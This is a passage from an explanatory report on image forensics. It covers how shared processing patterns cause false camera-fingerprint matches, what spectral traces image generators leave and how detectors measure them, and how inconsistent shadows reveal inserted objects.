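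A team at the University of Vigo worked out the form of this noise in *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern*. In simplified form, their model of a blurred area is

saved image = blurred image + a · g · P + other noise.

Here P is a fixed pattern with one value per pixel, a depends on the camera's ISO (light-sensitivity) setting, and g depends on the local brightness. To measure P, the team photographed subjects against plain backgrounds, subtracted the local average brightness and averaged what remained over many pictures. They also used an iPhone lighting effect that replaces the background with a uniform black of brightness 4, so any departure from 4 is added noise. This second method is easier, but it loses part of the pattern because the file can't store values below 0.

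They found seven versions of P, which depend on the iPhone model and the version of iOS. The iPhone 15 Pro and the iPhone 16 and 17 series all share one version, so portraits taken by different people on these phones have the same noise in their backgrounds. The reference pictures for all three iPhone 11 Pro owners included portraits, so P had contaminated all three fingerprints. One of these owners had posted only portraits, and that owner's fingerprint wrongly matched other people's portraits but not their ordinary photographs.

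The remedy is to search each small area of a picture for P and leave out the areas that contain it, both when estimating the fingerprint and when testing the disputed picture. On the three owners' pictures, this left only a few errors at a threshold of 60 and one missed match at 160. An earlier method used the phone's own depth map to choose the areas. For one picture, that method kept a region that was almost entirely artificial noise, and the score against the wrong phone was 1.71 million on a scale similar to the PCE. Searching for P lowered the score to 4.6. The remedy also helped on the newer iPhone 12 mini and iPhone 15, but it didn't separate the right phone from the wrong ones perfectly.

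Portrait mode can also mislead an analyst looking for edits. The blurred background keeps little of the sensor's fingerprint, so a map of missing PRNU could mark an untouched background as an insert. Finding P in the same area would give an innocent explanation for the missing PRNU.

### Samsung's diagonal patterns

On some Samsung phones, the shared pattern appears in ordinary photographs too. Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río (2025), in *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images*, estimated a fingerprint from a Galaxy S10 and tested it against pictures from other models. It matched most pictures from the global versions of the S9, S9+, S10 and S10+, whichever individual phone had taken them. It didn't match pictures from the versions sold in the United States, which have a different processor.

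The pattern appeared in the fingerprint's autocorrelation, its correlation with shifted copies of itself. A true PRNU pattern lines up only at zero shift, but this one also lined up at multiples of 60 pixels in one direction and 65 in the other, forming a diagonal row of peaks. The spacing suggests that the phone processes pictures in blocks, but the exact cause is unknown. The pattern must come from later processing, because it appeared in both the wide and telephoto cameras, which have separate sensors and so different PRNU.

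Samsung seems to have removed the pattern from newer Galaxy S phones, apart from traces in the S21+. It persists in the mid-range A series, including the A56 from 2025. On the A53 to A56, most pictures scored above 10,000 both against the phone that took them and against the wrong phone.

Estimating the fingerprint from raw files avoids this problem. Some Samsung phones have a PRO mode that saves the sensor's readings before the usual processing, and these raw files don't contain the diagonal pattern. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues estimated the S10's fingerprint from raw files and compared it with ordinary processed photographs. At a threshold of 60, the fingerprint matched 94 percent of the phone's own pictures and none from other phones. The processed photographs still contained the diagonal pattern, but it can raise the correlation only if the fingerprint contains it too.

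Most of the missed pictures were HDR photographs, which the phone assembles from several exposures. It shifts parts of the frame by a few pixels to align the exposures, so the fingerprint no longer lines up everywhere. The analyst also needs the phone itself to take raw pictures, which is a larger obstacle in casework. Downloaded photographs aren't enough, and the affected A-series phones can't save raw files.

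### Adobe's dithering

Pictures can share patterns that don't come from the camera. Butora and Bas (2024), in *The Adobe Hidden Feature and its Impact on Sensor Attribution*, investigated the Leica Q2's false matches and found them in pictures from only five of the seven sources. The metadata from all five mentioned Adobe software. Iuliani and colleagues had tried to exclude edited pictures by checking the metadata field that names the software, but these had evidently passed that check.

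Autocorrelation showed peaks on a grid of 128 by 128 pixels. Butora and Bas then gave Adobe's Lightroom program a raw image in which every pixel had the same value. The exported file should have been uniform too, but it contained the 128-pixel pattern. Lightroom and Camera Raw, Adobe's plug-in for Photoshop, both add this pattern just before converting the picture from 16 bits per colour to 8. The pattern has been in use since at least 2014.

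Adobe said it adds the noise for dithering. Rounding a smooth sky to 256 brightness levels can produce visible bands, and a little noise added before the rounding breaks them up. The program generates this noise from the same starting number every time, so every user gets the same pattern.

Adobe's pattern is much more dangerous than JPEG's grid because it repeats every 128 pixels instead of every 8. A repeating pattern also raises the PCE's denominator, so it can't push the score much above the square of its spacing, however strong it is. That limit is 64 for the JPEG grid, barely over the threshold, and 16,384 for Adobe's pattern.

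Subtracting one standard copy of the pattern doesn't remove it, because rounding changes the pattern according to the picture's content, and the pattern also differs by about 10 percent between types of processor. Butora and Bas instead cut each reference picture's residual into tiles of 128 by 128 pixels, averaged the tiles to estimate the pattern, and subtracted a scaled copy from each tile. This removed all the Leica's false matches, and the test still recognised 95 percent of the pictures from the right camera. The Nikon D780 and Z50 also had high false positive rates but showed no repeating pattern, and the cause of their false positives remains unknown.

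### Subtracting the score of similar phones

Finding and removing each pattern takes a separate investigation for every maker and software version. Loison and colleagues tried a correction that doesn't require knowing what the pattern is. They collected pictures from ten Google Pixel 10 Pro or Pro XL phones, ten Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultras and ten iPhone 17 Pro Maxes, and sorted the 30 phones into eight groups, each with the same model and software version. They used metadata to keep only pictures with the most common processing, in order to exclude unusual modes such as background blur. This filtering also made the phones harder to tell apart.

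Loison and colleagues used 20 pictures from each phone to make its fingerprint and another 20 for testing. They compared each of the 600 test pictures with the fingerprint of the right phone and of every other phone in the same group, which gave 600 correct pairings and 1,920 wrong ones. Holding the false positive rate at 5 percent required an ordinary PCE threshold between 213 and 2,652, depending on the group.

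Their corrected score is

corrected score = PCE against the candidate phone − average PCE against the other phones in its group.

In an invented example, one picture scores 700 against its own phone and 650, 640 and 660 against three others. A second picture, with less of the shared pattern, scores 250 against its own phone and 195, 205 and 200 against the others. Any fixed threshold low enough to accept the second picture's true phone also accepts all three wrong phones for the first. If we subtract from each phone's score the average of the other three, both true phones score 50 and every wrong phone scores below zero. The shared pattern raises all the scores for a picture by a similar amount, so the subtraction removes most of its effect.

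The table gives the true positive rate at a 5 percent false positive rate, which here is the share of pictures correctly matched to their own phone:

| Model and software | Phones | Ordinary PCE | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.1 | 4 | 11.2% | 93.8% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.2 | 4 | 13.8% | 90.0% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.0.1 | 2 | 32.5% | 77.5% |
| Pixel 10 Pro XL | 4 | 52.5% | 77.5% |
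| Pixel 10 Pro | 6 | 50.8% | 60.0% |
| Galaxy S25 Ultra, version ending YLR | 5 | 30.0% | 44.0% |
| Galaxy S25 Ultra, version ending CZF5 | 3 | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| Galaxy S25 Ultra, version ending BZBB | 2 | 47.5% | 70.0% |

The improvement on the iPhones is strong evidence that the sensor's own pattern survives the processing, since subtracting a group average couldn't create a difference between phones. On the Galaxy phones and the Pixel 10 Pro, the corrected score still misses 30 to 56 percent of the true matches.

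Loison and colleagues say that the method isn't ready for casework. No group has more than six phones, and two groups have only 40 pairings each of a picture with the wrong phone, so a 5 percent false positive rate amounts to two pictures. These groups are too small to measure much lower false positive rates, and falsely matching one innocent person's phone in twenty is far too many for a court. Loison and colleagues also set the thresholds on the same pictures they used to measure performance, and they recommend using separate phones for each in future.

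The correction also assumes that the group includes the phone that took the picture. In the experiment it always did, and that phone's high score raised the average subtracted from each wrong phone's score. If police have seized a suspect's phone but the picture came from an identical phone that nobody has found, the average would be lower and the seized phone's corrected score higher, so the published thresholds would produce more false matches than 5 percent. Analysts also need to know the model and software version to assemble the group, and that information may be missing from a picture that came through social media.

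### Naming the comparison group

On the first picture in the invented example, a PCE of 700 is only 50 points above the average for identical phones, though such a score used to be overwhelming evidence. An explanation that gives only the score and the threshold of 60 is therefore incomplete, even if the calculations are correct. A better one, with invented figures, might read: "The picture scores 700 against the suspect's phone. Against 40 other phones of the same model and software version, it scores between 630 and 670." If the other phones had scored between 680 and 720, a score of 700 would link the picture to the model but not to the suspect. Describing the comparison group also lets an opposing expert object that it is too small or that its phones ran different software.

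Assembling such a group is difficult. Loison and colleagues started from 37,765 pictures and ended up with groups of two to six phones.

The right group also depends on what else might have produced the picture. If the suspect says a friend with the same model took it, the analyst needs phones of that model. If the suspect says it is AI-generated, the analyst needs generated pictures too. In *Boon or Bane*, Klier and Baier (2026) compared 51 pictures from ChatGPT 5 and 99 from Adobe's Firefly Image 4 with the fingerprints of 22 phones. Every ChatGPT picture scored above 60, high enough to count as a match, against every phone, and so did 61 percent of the Firefly comparisons. An analyst who tested one of the ChatGPT pictures against only the suspect's phone would therefore have reported a false match. The false matches disappeared when Klier and Baier used only the central 512 by 512 pixels.

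## What traces do image generators leave in the frequency spectrum, and how are they measured?

Image generators tend to leave regular patterns, which appear as peaks in the Fourier spectrum of a single picture. An analyst can find these peaks without access to the program that made the picture, whereas a camera's fingerprint is irregular and can be recognised only by comparing the picture with a particular camera. It is harder to show what caused the peaks, because JPEG compression, resizing and camera software also produce regular patterns.

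Researchers also measure how energy is spread over the rest of the spectrum. Generated pictures can have too much energy at the highest frequencies or too little at the middle ones. Peaks come mainly from the steps where a generator enlarges the picture. Abnormal energy at the highest frequencies can come from the last of those steps or from the network's nonlinear operations. A shortage at the middle frequencies comes largely from the autoencoder, whose code is too small to hold fine detail.

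### How enlarging a grid copies its spectrum

A decoder turns a small grid of numbers into a large one. In *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images*, Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019) analyzed how this affects the spectrum of images from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are generators trained against a second network that learns to tell their pictures from real ones. A GAN typically doubles a grid by inserting a zero after every value, then filling the gaps with a filter that replaces each value with a weighted sum of the values around it.

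Take a row of N values x₀, x₁, …, with strengths F(k). After zero insertion the row has 2N values, and its spectrum is

F′(k) = Σ xₙ · e^(−2πik(2n)/2N) = Σ xₙ · e^(−2πikn/N) = F(k).

The zeros add nothing to the sum, and the factors of 2 cancel. But k now runs up to 2N − 1, and F(k + N) = F(k) because adding N to k shifts the phase by n complete cycles. The new spectrum therefore consists of two copies of the old one, side by side.

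The row 5, 3, 1, 3 has strengths 12, 4, 0, 4 at zero, one, two and three waves. Inserting zeros gives 5, 0, 3, 0, 1, 0, 3, 0, with strengths 12, 4, 0, 4, 12, 4, 0, 4. The 12 at zero waves is the sum of the values, which measures overall brightness. Its copy, at four waves across the eight pixels, is the strength of a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next. This pattern appears because every second pixel is black.

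The filter is meant to remove these copies. Nearest-neighbour interpolation, which repeats each value, turns the row into 5, 5, 3, 3, 1, 1, 3, 3, with strengths 24, 7.4, 0, 3.1, 0, 3.1, 0, 7.4. This removes the copy of the brightness but leaves weakened copies of the finer detail at three and five waves.

Many generators learn the filter during training, but training doesn't guarantee that the filter will cancel the copies. If it fills each gap with only 90 percent of the preceding value, the row becomes 5, 4.5, 3, 2.7, 1, 0.9, 3, 2.7. Every second pixel is a little too dark, and the strength at four waves is 1.2 instead of 0. In a picture, this appears as a faint checkerboard. A filter could suppress high frequencies more strongly, but Zhang and his co-authors point out that this might blur the picture enough to reveal that it was generated.

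Copied spectra also appear outside old GANs. *Fourier-Guided Attention Upsampling for Image Super-Resolution* (2025), a paper on enlarging low-resolution pictures, reports them with both learned filters and pixel shuffle, in which the network computes several values for each cell and arranges them as a block of pixels.

### Where the peaks fall in a 1,024-pixel picture

Suppose a decoder enlarges a code from 128 by 128 cells to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Inserting seven zeros after each value would produce eight copies of the spectrum in each dimension, centred on multiples of 128 frequency bins, where the bin number is the number of waves across the picture. The average brightness, at bin zero, is usually much stronger than any other component, so whatever remains of its copies after filtering stands out as peaks at bins 128, 256, 384 and 512. These peaks correspond to waves that repeat every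 8, 4, 2⅔ and 2 pixels. Bins above 512 mirror those below because the picture is real-valued. In two dimensions, the peaks lie on an 8 by 8 grid, counting the one at zero frequency.

Decoders usually reach a width of 1,024 pixels by doubling a 128-cell grid three times, to 256, 512 and 1,024. Unevenness from the first doubling alternates between neighboring cells. Each of those cells ends up 4 pixels wide, so the pattern repeats every 8 pixels. Unevenness from the second doubling repeats every 4 pixels, and unevenness from the third repeats every 2.

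Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, checked this on three generators of nearly the same design. The two that enlarge their code by a factor of 4 produced pictures with peaks at multiples of 1/4 wave per pixel, and the one that enlarges its code by a factor of 8 produced pictures with peaks at multiples of 1/8. The enlargement factor seemed to determine the peaks' positions, while training on different pictures made only minor differences.

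A pattern too faint to see can still produce a clear peak in the frequency spectrum. For example, a residual might contain a leftover wave with an amplitude of 0.1 brightness levels and noise of typically 3 levels. Summed over all 1,048,576 pixels, the wave reaches a strength of 0.1/2 × 1,048,576, or about 52,000. The noise mostly cancels, and its typical strength at any one frequency is 3 × √1,048,576, or about 3,100. The peak is therefore about 17 times as high as the noise around it.

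Published spectra usually look clearer than this because researchers average the spectra of about 1,000 pictures from one generator. An analyst with a single disputed picture has to find the pattern without that averaging.

### The highest frequencies and the claim that the trace is inherent

Researchers measure how energy is spread across frequencies by averaging the power (the squared strength) over all directions at each distance from the centre of the spectrum, which gives a curve called the radial spectrum. In photographs, power falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the frequency, so doubling the frequency leaves about a quarter of the power.

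Early studies found that GAN pictures departed from this curve at its upper end. *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images* (2019) reported that the power stayed roughly constant at the highest frequencies instead of falling. A simple detector based on this difference reached 99.2 percent accuracy on uncompressed, high-resolution pictures but was less accurate on heavily compressed or low-resolution ones. *Watch your Up-Convolution* (2020) attributed the difference to the steps that enlarge the image and concluded that such generators fail to reproduce the spectra of real pictures, so the defect seemed inherent.

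Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021), in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, tested that idea by changing only the last doubling in three GANs that generate faces of 128 by 128 pixels. They kept zero insertion in some versions and replaced it in others with nearest-neighbour interpolation or with bilinear interpolation, which fills each gap with a weighted average of its neighbours. They also varied the size and number of the filters that follow, and trained each version from scratch.

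All 15 versions with zero insertion had abnormal energy at the highest frequencies. Of the 24 with interpolation, 22 had a spectrum close to that of real photographs, with comparable picture quality. The 2019 detector, trained on pictures from each GAN's original version, detected between 68 and 99.9 percent of pictures from modified versions with zero insertion, but fewer than 1 percent of those from versions with interpolation.

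The change didn't always work. In a GAN that alters existing photographs, bilinear interpolation removed the discrepancy but nearest-neighbour interpolation did not. Chandrasegaran and colleagues didn't claim that the change would work for every generator, and they needed only a counterexample. A generator can reproduce the decay of real photographs, so normal decay is no evidence that a picture is real. Abnormal decay can still be a useful sign, but an explanation has to link it to generators known to produce it.

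The experiment is less direct evidence about spectral peaks, because it covered the top quarter of the frequency range, where the last doubling has most influence. A change there doesn't necessarily remove an 8-pixel pattern left by an earlier doubling. Two years later, Corvi and colleagues examined a much wider range of generators and found artefacts in all of them. Some recent generators had weaker spectral peaks, but a regular pattern usually remained in the autocorrelation of their residuals.

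### The spectral tail

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, propose a different trace at the top of the spectrum. They observe that some generated pictures have too much high-frequency energy and others too little, so the total is an unreliable cue. What the pictures share is the shape of the curve. In photographs, the radial spectrum keeps falling to the end. In generated pictures, it falls and then turns upwards just before the highest frequency. They measure this "spectral tail uplift" as

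Δ = log₁₀ S(1) − min log₁₀ S(ρ),

where S is the radial spectrum, ρ is the frequency on a scale that ends at 1, and the minimum is taken over the upper part of the range. A curve that falls all the way has Δ = 0. At Δ = 0.12, the power at the end is about a third higher than at the lowest point.

Their explanation starts with the way a neural network alternates between filters and activations. An activation is a simple function applied to each value separately, such as one that sets negative values to zero. A filter can strengthen or weaken a wave, but only an activation can create one at a new frequency. Squaring cos t, for example, gives ½ + ½ cos 2t, which contains a wave of twice the frequency. Each layer can repeat the process, moving energy towards the high end of the spectrum if the filters let the new waves through.

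To test this, they passed photographs and artificial noise through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator:

| Version of the autoencoder | Δ for noise | Δ for photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, unchanged | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Trained, activations removed | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Activations kept, random weights | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Eight other autoencoders behaved the same way. The uplift evidently depends on both the activations and the training. But removing the activations from a trained network disrupts everything else the network does, so the test doesn't establish that the energy travels by exactly the route described. The proofs also leave out several parts of a real decoder, including the enlarging steps.

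By this account, Chandrasegaran's modified GANs should also have an uplift, since they have activations and were trained. But Chandrasegaran and colleagues compared the spectra by eye, so they might have missed a small upturn. If the uplift occurs in all trained generators, it is a better candidate for an inherent trace than the decay was. However, nobody has yet tried hard to remove it, so it may be less permanent than it looks.

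The uplift was still visible in the average spectrum after JPEG compression at quality 60. Li and colleagues' detector uses this cue only as a guide during training, and classifies pictures without calculating a spectrum. An explanation that gave Δ as the reason for that detector's verdict would therefore describe a measurement the detector never made.

### Missing energy at the middle frequencies

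Corvi and colleagues also compared photographs with generated pictures at 0.2 to 0.5 waves per pixel, the range of patterns that repeat every 2 to 5 pixels. They compared each generator's pictures with the photographs it was trained on, so that differences in subject matter would not skew the results. The photographs followed the expected curve almost perfectly and usually had more energy in this range than the generated pictures. Photographs also concentrate their energy in the horizontal and vertical directions, and the generated pictures reproduced diagonal detail poorly.

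Much of the loss arises in the autoencoder. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, explain that developers train autoencoders largely to minimize the squared difference between input and output. When the code has no room for a detail such as sensor noise, the output with the smallest expected error is the average of the possibilities, which is smooth. In pictures that AI tools had edited locally, they found that passing through the autoencoder accounted for 97 percent of the change in the spectrum in areas the edit was supposed to leave alone.

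The denoising steps may add to the shortage of fine variation in newly generated content. According to *Order within Chaos* (2026), a paper on locating AI edits, the denoiser is also trained on squared error, so it tends to produce too little of this variation. Nebioglu and colleagues found that denoising contributed less than 2 percent of the change, but they measured areas where the denoiser was not meant to generate new content.

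A shortage of mid-frequency energy is a broad cue that is easy to produce by accident. Corvi and colleagues found that photographs from FFHQ, a popular collection of faces, had spectra like those of images from some generators, because the collection's makers had resized the photographs, which smoothed away fine detail. The shortage could therefore mean that someone shrank or denoised a genuine photograph.

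Detectors still use such broad measures. *AIGI-26* (2026), a test collection of pictures from recent generators, comes with a detector that divides the spectrum into 16 rings and four directions and compares their energy. It first shrinks large pictures to 128 pixels on the longer side. In a 1,024-pixel picture, this merges each 8-pixel repeat into one pixel, so this part of the detector can't measure the decoder peaks, and an explanation of its verdict that cited an 8-pixel pattern would be false.

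### A detector that uses only the peaks

Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Spectral Peaks*, built a detector that makes only one measurement:

1. It applies a high-pass filter, which compares each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings and so leaves mainly fine detail and noise.
2. It calculates the spectrum of the result and averages the strengths at the positions of the 8 by 8 grid. In a 1,024-pixel picture, these are the multiples of 128 bins in each direction, 64 values out of more than a million.
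3. It flags the picture if the average exceeds a threshold, which Mandelli and colleagues set so that 5 percent of the genuine photographs in a separate collection would exceed it.

The detector learns nothing from examples of generated pictures. A second version averages over a 16 by 16 grid, to catch patterns that repeat every 16 pixels. Mandelli and colleagues ran both on 1,000 pictures from each of eight generators, with no compression, resizing or other processing. The true positive rates were:

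| Generator | 8 by 8 grid | 16 by 16 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Flux 1.1 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Leonardo AI | 100% | 100% |
| Midjourney | 100% | 99.7% |
| DALL·E 3 | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| Flux.1 | 64.4% | 51.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 59.4% | 97.4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.6% | 33.4% |
| Starry AI | 30.4% | 23.3% |

The detection rates for the 8 by 8 grid average 76 percent. The paper prints 86 percent, which doesn't match its own figures. For half the generators, a calculation an analyst could do with basic software detects nearly every picture. For Starry AI it misses about seven in ten, so a low score is weak evidence that a picture is genuine.

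Comparing the two columns also indicates where each generator leaves energy. The larger grid includes all 64 positions of the smaller one plus 192 others. If a generator leaves no energy at the additional positions, they dilute the average and the rate falls, as it does for Stable Diffusion XL. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has a much higher rate on the larger grid, so its pictures must have energy at the additional positions.

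*OP4KSR* (2026) describes a possible source of this longer pattern. Its program for enlarging pictures to 4K resolution uses a transformer, a type of network, to process the compressed code in small tiles. When the program unpacks the tiles into cells, slight fixed differences between the cells of a tile repeat from one tile to the next, most noticeably in flat areas. With tiles of 2 by 2 cells and a decoder that enlarges eightfold, the pattern would repeat every 16 pixels. Stable Diffusion 3.5 also uses a transformer with such tiles.

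An explanation based on this detector could read (with invented figures): "After high-pass filtering, the average strength at the 64 frequencies that fit an 8-pixel grid is 9.2. Of 2,000 genuine, uncompressed photographs, 5 percent exceed 4.1, and the highest value is 6.0." The detector's decision rests entirely on these measurements. When Mandelli and colleagues erased the peaks, it mostly failed, as it should, while the performance of most learned detectors hardly changed.

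The 5 percent false positive rate is too high for a court, and it applies only to photographs like those used to set the threshold. Mandelli and colleagues left out SynthBuster, an earlier detector that also relies on frequency peaks, because it flagged too many genuine pictures in their tests.

Giving a learned model the entire spectrum doesn't automatically help. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection*, trained a small network on the spectra of 16,000 real and 16,000 generated pictures, from a collection covering five generators. It reached about 85 percent accuracy, and its best version about 86 percent. They first resized every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which would have moved or destroyed many of the peaks. We also can't tell from the network's accuracy which frequencies mattered.

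### Innocent causes of peaks

JPEG compression is the most common source of peaks that can be mistaken for a generator's. Its 8 by 8 blocks put energy at multiples of one eighth of a cycle per pixel, the same frequencies as a decoder that upsamples eightfold. Both grids normally start at the picture's top left corner, so their alignment doesn't distinguish them. For this reason, Mandelli and colleagues used only uncompressed pictures and excluded two generators that deliver JPEG files. Corvi and colleagues found that strong JPEG compression completely hid Stable Diffusion's pattern behind its own, so the peaks an analyst sees may come from the compression and not the generator.

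A generator can learn the JPEG grid. Corvi and colleagues found the grid in bedroom pictures from two generators and traced it to the training photographs, all of which had been JPEG-compressed at quality 75. When the same two types of generator were trained on another collection, in which the grid was barely visible, their pictures didn't have it. A JPEG grid in a file therefore doesn't prove that the picture was ever saved as a JPEG.

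It is essential to compare the peaks with those in genuine photographs saved at the same JPEG quality. Peaks at positions that JPEG doesn't normally use, such as those from a pattern repeating every 16 pixels, are more informative. These can also come from JPEG, which often stores colour at half resolution and so stretches its colour blocks over 16 pixels, so the analyst should look for the pattern in the brightness values.

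Editing programs and cameras can also add peaks. The dithering pattern from Adobe's programs repeats every 128 pixels, so in a 1,024-pixel picture it can put energy at every eighth bin, including bins 128, 256, 384 and 512. Peaks at the multiples of eight between those four would point to Adobe. The camera's colour mosaic repeats every 2 pixels, so a lone peak at bin 512 is weak evidence of a generator.

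Resizing creates peaks for the same reason a decoder does, since both compute new pixels from a grid of a different size. *ForgeryVCR* (2026), a system that gives forensic tools to a vision-language model, lists both GANs and ordinary resizing as causes of high-frequency peaks. Resizing also moves existing peaks. If someone shrinks a generated picture from 1,024 to 768 pixels, the 8-pixel pattern becomes a 6-pixel pattern, with peaks at bins 128, 256 and 384. The 8 by 8 grid for a 768-pixel picture consists of multiples of 96, so the detector would check bin 384 and miss the other two. Rotation turns all the peaks by the same angle and adds interpolation marks of its own.

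AI enlargement tools are a harder case because they may leave real decoder peaks in a genuine photograph. Many of them use the same kinds of network as image generators.

### Laundered images

Laundered images are an extreme case of the same problem. Stable Diffusion can start from an existing picture instead of random noise, and a "strength" setting between 0 and 1 controls how far the result may depart from it. At 0, the program only encodes the picture and decodes it again, without adding noise or denoising, so a real photograph comes out looking almost identical but carries the decoder's traces.

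Mandelli, Bestagini and Tubaro (2024), in *When Synthetic Traces Hide Real Content*, laundered about 1,000 photographs of faces with four versions of Stable Diffusion. A detector trained to tell real faces from generated ones, but not trained on laundered images, labelled the great majority of these photographs synthetic. Nebioglu and colleagues found that another detector flagged as synthetic 91 percent of real photographs that had only been through an autoencoder.

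Peaks therefore show that a picture passed through a decoder, but not whether the scene in it is real. Mandelli and colleagues warn that if investigators believe a laundered photograph of child sexual abuse is synthetic, they may not look for the child. Laundering also made it much harder to identify the camera model.

The rest of the spectrum helps to tell the cases apart. On average, the real photographs had no peaks. The laundered versions had peaks, but their spectra otherwise looked like those of the real photographs, with energy concentrated at low frequencies. Fully generated pictures usually had peaks and a more spread-out spectrum, though those from SD-XL-turbo, one of the four versions, did not. Mandelli and colleagues built on these differences with two detectors that work in sequence. One separates real pictures from everything that has been through a generator, and the other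 separates laundered pictures from fully generated ones. They report that the pair works well even after compression and resizing. But both detectors are learned networks, so their scores are harder to explain than the spectra.

### Splices and local differences

In a composite, the rest of the picture can serve as the reference, and JPEG compression offers one way to compare the regions. For each block of 8 by 8 pixels, JPEG calculates 64 coefficients, each measuring how much of one wave pattern the block contains. It then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result.

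Suppose a photograph was first saved with a quantization step of 5 for some coefficient, so its values are 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and so on. A forger pastes in a soldier and saves the result with a step of 3. Dividing the background's values by 3 and rounding gives 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, so 1, 4 and 6 hardly ever occur there. The soldier's blocks have no such gaps, unless the forger happened to paste the soldier at the one position in 64 where the old block grid lines up with the new one. A histogram of the coefficients in each region shows the difference, and the explanation can include the missing values.

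The test is limited because the gaps mostly disappear if the last save is much coarser than the first. A caption or logo added to a genuine photograph also lacks them, so the analyst has to consider what the region contains.

Resampling leaves another local sign. A forger who enlarges the soldier by a quarter makes the program compute new pixels between the old ones. With simple linear interpolation, every fifth pixel is an exact copy of an old one, and the four in between are averages of two. Averaging reduces noise, so the noise level in the soldier rises and falls every 5 pixels. This produces a peak at one fifth of a cycle per pixel in the spectrum of the residual's absolute value. The rest of the picture has no such peak, whereas resizing the whole photograph would have produced one everywhere.

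All spectral measurements are harder in small regions. The 0.1-level wave described earlier was 17 times as strong as the typical noise in a full 1,024-pixel picture. In a 64-by-64-pixel window, its strength would be about 205 against typical noise of 192, so it would be indistinguishable from the noise.

AI editing disturbs the comparison because many tools pass the whole picture through the autoencoder. *DiffusionPrint* (2026), which presents a method for locating AI edits, found that this moves the spectrum of unedited areas towards that of generated content. A map of mid-frequency energy could then mark the entire picture. *Order within Chaos* suggests looking instead at the border of the edit. At each denoising step, the tool combines newly generated cells inside the chosen area with cells from the original outside it. Because the two sets have different statistics, a faint seam can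 remain where they meet after decoding.

Some tools paste the original pixels back outside the edited area. This restores the contrast between the edited and original regions, but Nebioglu and colleagues found that it also makes most learned detectors miss the edit.

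## How can light and shadow show that a picture is false?

Shrinking a photograph moves its spectral peaks and weakens its sensor fingerprint, and heavy compression can erase both. But a shadow that falls to the left in the original still falls to the left in a small, blocky copy, so an analyst can check the lighting in a picture like the officer's, which came through social media. Kee, O'Brien and Farid (2013), in *Exposing Photo Manipulation with Inconsistent Shadows*, give this as a reason to use lighting as evidence. They also point out that people are poor at judging whether shadows agree, even in simple scenes, so looking isn't enough.

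### One light, one meeting point

A point on an object, its shadow and the light source lie on one straight line, because the object blocks the light travelling along it. A camera without lens distortion keeps straight lines in the scene straight in the picture. So a line drawn in the picture from a shadow point through the matching object point leads to the light's position. If there is only one light, all such lines meet at one point, as Farid explains in *Photo forensics from lighting shadows and reflections*.

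The rule involves only three points at a time, so the shape of the ground doesn't matter. Cropping doesn't matter either, since the meeting point can lie far outside the frame. The rule also covers sunlight. The sun's rays are practically parallel in the scene but converge in the image, as railway tracks do in a photograph.

In an invented picture with coordinates that run right and up, the tip of one post is at (3, 2.5) and the tip's shadow is at (4, 0). A line from the shadow through the tip goes 1 unit left for every 2.5 up, so it reaches (0, 10). The tip of another post is at (−4, 2) and its shadow is at (−5, 0). The line through these points goes 1 unit right for every 2 up and also reaches (0, 10), so the light must be there.

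A forger now inserts a figure whose head is at (8, 3), with the head's shadow at (8, 0). The line from the shadow through the head runs straight up and stays at least 8 units from the light. It would have to lean about 39° to the left to agree with the posts. Farid exposed an inserted car this way in 2015. The lines from the surrounding shadows met at one point, and the lines from the car missed it.

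### From lines to wedges

The rule needs matching points on an object and its shadow, and few objects have points as easy to match as the tip of a post. An analyst can't tell exactly which part of a rounded shoulder cast which part of its shadow, and a small error can move the meeting point a long way. Suppose that a genuine shadow at (5, 0) comes from a point at (4, 2). The line through them also leads to (0, 10), but it is nearly parallel to the line from the shadow at (4, 0). If the analyst marks the tip of that post 0.1 units too far right, the two lines meet at a height of 7.1 instead of 10. If the mark is 0.1 units too far left, they meet at 16.7. An analyst who required an exact meeting point would therefore wrongly reject genuine photographs.

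Kee and colleagues replace each line with a wedge. The analyst marks a point in the shadow, then draws two lines from it that comfortably enclose every part of the object that could have cast the shadow there. The light must lie somewhere in that wedge, at any distance from the point.

Each edge of a wedge gives one linear inequality. If the tip of the post at (3, 2.5) is uncertain by 0.2 units to either side, a light at (x, y) lies in its wedge when

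x + 0.48y − 4 ≥ 0 and 4 − x − 0.32y ≥ 0.

With the same uncertainty, the other post requires

x − 0.4y + 5 ≥ 0 and 0.6y − x − 5 ≥ 0.

All four hold in a small area around (0, 10), which runs from a height of 8.3 to 12.5 and extends 0.9 units to either side. The inserted figure adds

x + 0.067y − 8 ≥ 0 and 8 + 0.067y − x ≥ 0.

Everywhere in the area that the posts allow, the left side of the figure's first inequality is below −6, so no position satisfies all six inequalities. The figure's wedge reaches only 4° to either side of vertical, and it would have to reach 33° to touch the area.

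A computer can run this check on dozens of shadows at once with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best point that satisfies a set of linear inequalities. Kee and colleagues give each inequality a slack variable, the amount by which the light's position may break it, and the program finds the position with the least total slack. A total of zero means one light could explain every shadow. In the example, a light at (0, 10) requires no slack for the posts but 7.3 for the figure.

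The program has to run the test twice because the light may be behind the camera. In that case the lines still meet at one point, but on the other side of the shadows, away from the objects, so every wedge points the opposite way. The shadows conflict only if both versions fail. In the example, the reversed wedges of the two posts spread apart, so the second version fails too.

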